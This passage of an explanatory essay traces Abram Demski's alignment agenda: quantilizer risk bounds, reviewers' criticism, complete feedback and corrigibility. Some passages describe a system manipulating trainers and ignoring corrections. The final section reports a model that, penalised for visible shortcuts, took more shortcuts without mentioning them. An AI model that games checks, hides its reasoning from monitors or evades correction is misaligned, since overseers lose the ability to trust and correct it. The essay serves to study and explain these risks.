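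Demski also split reinterpretable feedback into two demands. *Robust listening* means that the system can never entirely ignore people, and *arbitrary reinterpretation* means that it can completely change its view of what their feedback meant. The two are in tension because a system with unlimited freedom to reinterpret could decide that "stop" means "continue".

Demski's solution was to treat feedback differently in different rounds. The first round takes all of it literally. Suppose a customer gives an answer five stars but comments that it turned out to be false. The first round's loss function might count only the stars, while systems in later rounds should understand the comment and discount the rating. If people penalise a behaviour, the first round rules out systems that engage in it. People can also penalise systems that fail to penalise the behaviour in other systems.

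Literal obedience in the first round guarantees that human feedback influences the result. Demski's conclusion that feedback would always have "total control" is too strong, because later systems could still explain the feedback away unless the first round had selected systems that would not.

The new version also resembles alignment researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. In that method, a person answers difficult questions with help from copies of an AI model, engineers train a faster model to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats with the new model. Demski kept this cycle but replaced the person and their helpers with a quantilizer. After each round, engineers would train an efficient model to approximate the resulting distribution of systems, then sample from that model to get the next quantilizer.

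Christiano's method keeps a person in charge at every step, which may make it safer but could limit it to problems that people know how to break down. Demski wanted the system to improve on human reasoning, using people's own criticisms of it. He argued that if some kind of reasoning could not be approved as safe even after many rounds of such improvement, no robustly aligned method could use it. Shah, who doubted that systems needed to learn at every level, found this a more appealing goal than the original requirements.

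In practice, people would want to add feedback as they saw how the systems behaved. Demski warned that a partly trained system might by then be so sure of its own interpretation that it would dismiss their corrections. Running more rounds before people had given enough feedback could produce nonsense, or a capable system with harmful aims. He did not know how to tell when another round was safe, and admitted that this put robust listening "at serious risk".

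### Why Demski came to doubt quantilizers

By the time he posted the second version, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. The c/q bound applies to one round, but his scheme uses many. If each round samples from the top 10% of what the previous round produced, the bound grows tenfold each time:

| Rounds | Upper bound on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 (safe distribution) | 0.1% |
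| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 100% |

After three rounds the bound guarantees nothing. The true risk could be much lower, but the reason to use quantilizers was the guarantee. Sampling more cautiously, from the top half each round, only delays the problem, because the bound still doubles every round and passes 100% at the tenth.

Demski suggested that if each round improves the value functions and safe distributions, later systems should be better at recognising and avoiding catastrophes. The risk added by each round could then shrink fast enough for the total to stay small. For example, if the first round adds a 1% risk and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. But he could not show that the improvements would reduce the risk by enough.

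Another problem is that a quantilizer picks at random from its best options, so it will sometimes pick a poor value function. That function can lead to a worse system, which supplies a bad input to the next round, and the scheme doesn't guarantee that the error will be corrected.

Good systems may also be too rare for the bound to help. Suppose one in a million systems in the safe distribution is both capable and aligned with people, and ten in a million are just as capable but have other values. To find the good one, the quantilizer must use a q of about one in a million. But c is at least ten in a million, so the bound, c/q, is at least 10, or 1,000%, which is useless. For the bound to help, the safe distribution would already have to favor good systems heavily.

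In the comments, Demski proposed sampling small changes to an existing good system instead of searching among all possible systems. Harmful changes would then need to be rare only among systems similar to the original. But a changed system could give almost the same answers as the original and still prefer a successor with the opposite values. Engineers would also need to compare the successors, and the successors' successors, which makes sampling harder at each step. Demski also suggested stopping unless each new system was better in several ways and had perhaps half the risk of catastrophe. However, the existing systems would have to estimate that risk, and a single bad estimate could be disastrous.

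### The reviewers' criticism

Perret and his co-reviewers assessed the agenda six months later and discussed only the first version. They complained that Demski had not defined "feedback" or "process", and that researchers needed a much clearer idea of "learning" before adding layers of feedback. They also found the quantilizer material too technical for the rest of the post. They understood why he wanted to show that a solution might be possible, but they would have put the details in a separate post, with more diagrams, and limited the agenda post to reporting how well the scheme met the requirements.

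The complaint about readability was fair. Shimi had commented on the original post that he agreed with everything before the section on quantilizers but did not understand that section well enough to have an opinion. Splitting the post would have helped readers like him.

The reviewers' complaint about definitions points to a flaw in the scheme's design as well as in its explanation. Demski did define learning within his scheme, as a change in beliefs about starting distributions, and the reviewers quoted that definition. But he did not specify how a person's remark becomes such a change, which is also why the first version could not reinterpret feedback. The reviewers mentioned that the scheme fell short on this requirement but did not connect the two problems. They also did not discuss *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where Demski had already proposed a remedy and explained his doubts about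 the whole approach.

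## What became of the agenda after the review

There is no known reply from Demski to the review, but he had already briefly discussed two of its objections in the comments on *Normativity*, his philosophical companion to the agenda, posted on 18 November 2020.

In that post, Demski explains why he expects the levels to go on forever. What someone should do depends on their goals and beliefs, and on how these ought to combine into a decision, which is itself uncertain. Anyone who claims to have listed everything that matters can still doubt how to use the list, which adds another level. Demski uses "normativity" for all the information people would get by unpacking "should" in this way without stopping. This definition is more precise than "correct behaviour", though still not formal.

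Demski had remarked that a system would at some point reason so much like people that the remaining gaps would not matter. This puzzled Shimi, who later co-wrote the review, because it seemed to mean that people could stop teaching at some level after all. Demski replied that they could stop after a certain *amount* of learning. Once the system was unsure about roughly the same things as its teachers, it could extend their habits of reasoning to levels they had never discussed.

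If the system and its teachers are uncertain in the same way, collapsing the levels can work even if the useful information in them never runs out. This weakens the reviewers' objection that the information must be finite. But Demski admitted that saying what counts as the same uncertainty would require a definition of people's philosophical standards, which nobody has.

Another reader, Bunthut, argued that any working design must hold some assumptions fixed. Demski compared his goal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but can run a huge range of programs. Solomonoff induction is more rigid because it can learn many programs but must always judge them by Bayes' rule. Demski wanted a system with a fixed core that could learn any way of choosing hypotheses. Such a system would have fewer starting assumptions, but the reviewers' worry that the outcome would depend on them still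 applies.

### What feedback means

Demski collected ten posts on the subject in a sequence called *Pointing at Normativity*. Six predate the review, and the next did not appear until 2023. By then he had moved from quantilizers to more basic questions about meaning and trust.

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski adopts a philosophical theory on which a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. Paris and a map of Paris carry equal information about each other, but the map is about the city because the cartographer changed the map to fit the city.

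This is relevant to reinterpretable feedback, which requires a system to work out what people meant. In Demski's example, someone blurts out "your hair is a mess". The listener might infer dislike, or a friendship close enough for teasing, but the speaker was only trying to describe the hair. A similar distinction between what a listener can infer and what the speaker meant could help a system interpret customer ratings. If a customer gives five stars to cheer up a nervous trainee, the system might infer that the customer is kind, but the customer did not mean the rating as an accurate description of the answer.

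A standard objection to such theories is the case of a perfect human being assembled by chance in a swamp. The theories seem to imply that his thoughts mean nothing, since nothing has optimised them. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a follow-up post, replies that his thoughts still make the most sense as attempts to match the world, much as a chess grandmaster's moves make sense as attempts to win. On this view, whether something counts as optimised depends on how well this kind of explanation works, regardless of the thing's history.

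Demski develops the theory in *Meaning & Agency*, posted on 19 December 2023, where he says that meaning depends on who is doing the optimising. Scientists and other communities, for example, each maintain their own sense of "theory". This partly answers Perret's objection that language has no single ideal of correct usage, because it would let a system learn one standard for newspapers and another for novels. Demski does not present it as a response to the review.

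He also defines when one reasoner *endorses* another's belief. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a coin a 50% chance of having landed heads, and Bob then looks at it. Alice endorses his belief if, on learning that he now gives heads a probability *p*, she would also give it *p*. In symbols:

P<sub>Alice</sub>(heads | Bob's probability of heads is *p*) = *p*

Demski hoped to use this idea to compare how far people trust different sources. If Alice would follow Carol's judgement even after hearing Bob's, but would not follow Bob's after hearing Carol's, she trusts Carol more. A commenter showed that trusting one source over a second, and the second over a third, does not guarantee trusting the first over the third. Imagine three advisers and a hidden coin:

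- Ann names the side the coin landed on and is wrong 1% of the time.
- Ben does the same and is wrong 25% of the time.
- Cat reveals only whether Ann is wrong.

You would follow Ann over Ben, and Ben over Cat, whose reports alone tell you nothing about the coin. But you would not always follow Ann over Cat, because when Cat reports a mistake you should bet against Ann. Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether another measure would avoid it. The problem matters for his agenda because Cat gives feedback about feedback, and a system that ranked its sources only by reliability would have no suitable rank for her.

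### Complete feedback

By early November 2024, Demski had returned to the agenda's central problem in a short post about what he called complete feedback. He explained the idea using logical induction, a theory of reasoning developed at MIRI that works like a betting market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Traders that bet well get richer and so have more influence on later prices.

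Feedback is complete if people can add any trader to this market, and partial if they can give feedback on only some of the statements. In reinforcement learning, for example, people supply rewards, and the system forms its own hypotheses about what produces them. Someone who objects to one of those hypotheses cannot say so directly. With complete feedback, they can add a trader that predicts the trades of the one they object to and makes the opposite trades, selling ten shares whenever it buys ten.

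This is a new version of the agenda's requirement for whole-process feedback. In 2020, Demski struggled to see how a system could learn from criticism of its hypotheses without a top level that nobody could criticise. In the market, a correction is one more trader, and people can add another to oppose it.

The market also comes closest to providing the definitions the reviewers wanted. Giving feedback means adding a trader, learning means moving money between traders, and the process is everything the traders do. But Demski did not spell these definitions out. One reader asked how adding a trader gave feedback and wanted to see the mathematics. Demski agreed that his explanation was inadequate. He said it had begun as a quick private message and that the idea deserved a better write-up. In May 2026 the post had 14 points on the Alignment Forum, the lowest score in the sequence.

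Demski presented complete feedback as a weak form of corrigibility, or openness to human correction. If the system predicts that its user will soon say that doing nothing is best, it will stop immediately. A user who doesn't want it to stop early can plan to say "stop from now until I tell you otherwise" instead.

A system that acts on predicted feedback could manipulate people into giving the feedback it prefers. Demski proposes that the system accept all past feedback but trust future feedback only if it is *legitimate*. People would train it to treat feedback obtained by manipulation as illegitimate.

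The system could still go wrong in two ways. A trader with enough starting money might buy statements that lead the system to manipulate its trainers into rewarding that trader. People would have to notice this and give feedback against it. The system might also have a mistaken idea of legitimacy and modify itself to ignore corrections it considered corrupt. Demski did not know how to remove the incentive to manipulate people and the incentive to ignore corrections at the same time. He also left open what guarantees were possible about a system's learning when every part of it was subject to feedback.

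Demski claimed that complete feedback was in some sense necessary for a safe system, but not that it would be sufficient. He argued that with partial feedback there will always be harmful hypotheses that no feedback can rule out, such as the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical reward button.

This answers the reviewers' complaint that Demski had not shown his requirements to be critical for safety more directly than *Four Motivations* does, and it gives a good reason to want feedback on hypotheses. But a hypothesis might never gain control of the system even if people cannot rule it out, and people who can rule it out might fail to recognise it. Shah's case for relying on tests and gradual improvement therefore still holds.

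Another reader questioned whether corrections would last. If people insert a false belief about bioweapons to keep a system from helping someone build them, but training constantly pushes the system towards accurate predictions, it may learn to get around the false belief. The reader thought developers should instead give the system accurate beliefs and make it unwilling to share dangerous ones.

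Demski also wanted systems to refuse dangerous requests, but he did not think developers could separate beliefs from actions so neatly. A widely trusted system can change the world just by making predictions. Even a system trained only on feedback about whether statements are true may contain hypotheses that use predictions as actions, and that feedback cannot rule them out.

The two agreed that accuracy sometimes can't decide between predictions. If a system predicts that it will stand up and then does, it was correct, but it could have been just as correct by predicting that it would stay seated. The reader had no objection to using feedback to choose between self-fulfilling predictions. The objection is stronger when a correction conflicts with the evidence. In a betting market, a trader that keeps losing money also loses influence, which could happen to a trader that people added as a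 correction.

### Predictions and evidence

In a 2025 post on what he called *judgements*, Demski looked more closely at how much influence feedback should have. He argued that predictions and evidence are the same kind of thing, and that a source can act as both.

In an ordinary betting market, a judge decides which bets pay out. Demski treats the judge as a trader with unlimited money. If the judge will always pay $1 for a share, nobody will sell it for less, and the price rises to $1. Traders that aim for a price between zero and $1, or that have less money, provide weaker evidence.

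These two options resemble the methods for uncertain feedback that Demski had compared in *Learning Normativity*. A trader with unlimited money that holds the price at 90 cents is like a Jeffrey update to 90%. A trader with a small budget is more like virtual evidence, because it pushes the price in one direction and the final price depends on what other traders believe.

The market also suggests an answer to the reviewers' question about what would give feedback on a general principle such as Occam's razor. Demski describes traders that buy shares in simple statements. If those statements later turn out to be true, the traders make money and the principle gains influence, which it loses if they turn out to be false. This doesn't help with statements that nobody can ever settle, where Demski says people have to rely on their existing trust in simplicity.

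Choosing how much money to give human feedback still involves a tradeoff. Unlimited money makes the feedback a gold standard that nothing can overrule, but with limited money it can lose its influence even when it is right. Demski suggests that some traders could safely have unlimited money, such as one that only keeps a statement's probability from falling below 5%. This fails if another trader with unlimited money bets that the statement is false.

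Demski thought AI developers would need something like this for questions without reliable answers. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics, he wrote, because developers can give good feedback on the results. On a philosophical question, people may be about as confident in an argument as in their own view of its conclusion, so the argument and the view should each be able to count as evidence about the other.

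A commenter objected that only people's initial intuitions would anchor the philosophical conclusions this process reached. Proofs can settle a bet in mathematics, but two people with different ethical intuitions could follow the same method and disagree permanently. The reviewers had made much the same point in 2021 about systems that examine themselves, and the market does not solve the problem.

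### Later work and a related result

Other researchers have built little on the agenda. A LessWrong post from February 2021, *Learning Normativity: Language*, took its title from the agenda's name and its main example, language. Another LessWrong user later suggested that developers could test alignment on language, since learning how people use words might resemble learning what they value.

Demski's own technical work turned to the tiling problem, the question of when an agent would trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. In late 2024, in *Seeking Collaborators*, he invited people to work on it with him through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He was not being paid for the project and asked readers to support his work through Patreon. He hoped that realistic enough theorems would yield principles for trust between people and AI systems, which connects the project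 to his earlier questions about legitimacy and endorsement.

This work has produced theorems about self-trust in decision-making. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recalls presenting his latest results at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where the researcher Scott Garrabrant became excited about improving them by letting instances of an agent communicate. But no known theorem, algorithm or experiment shows how to meet the agenda's nine requirements.

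Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes an accidental case of feedback on reasoning. During one training run, Google applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This did not test Demski's proposal. The penalty applied to visible text, whereas he wants people to be able to give feedback on the whole process, including reasoning that the text leaves out.
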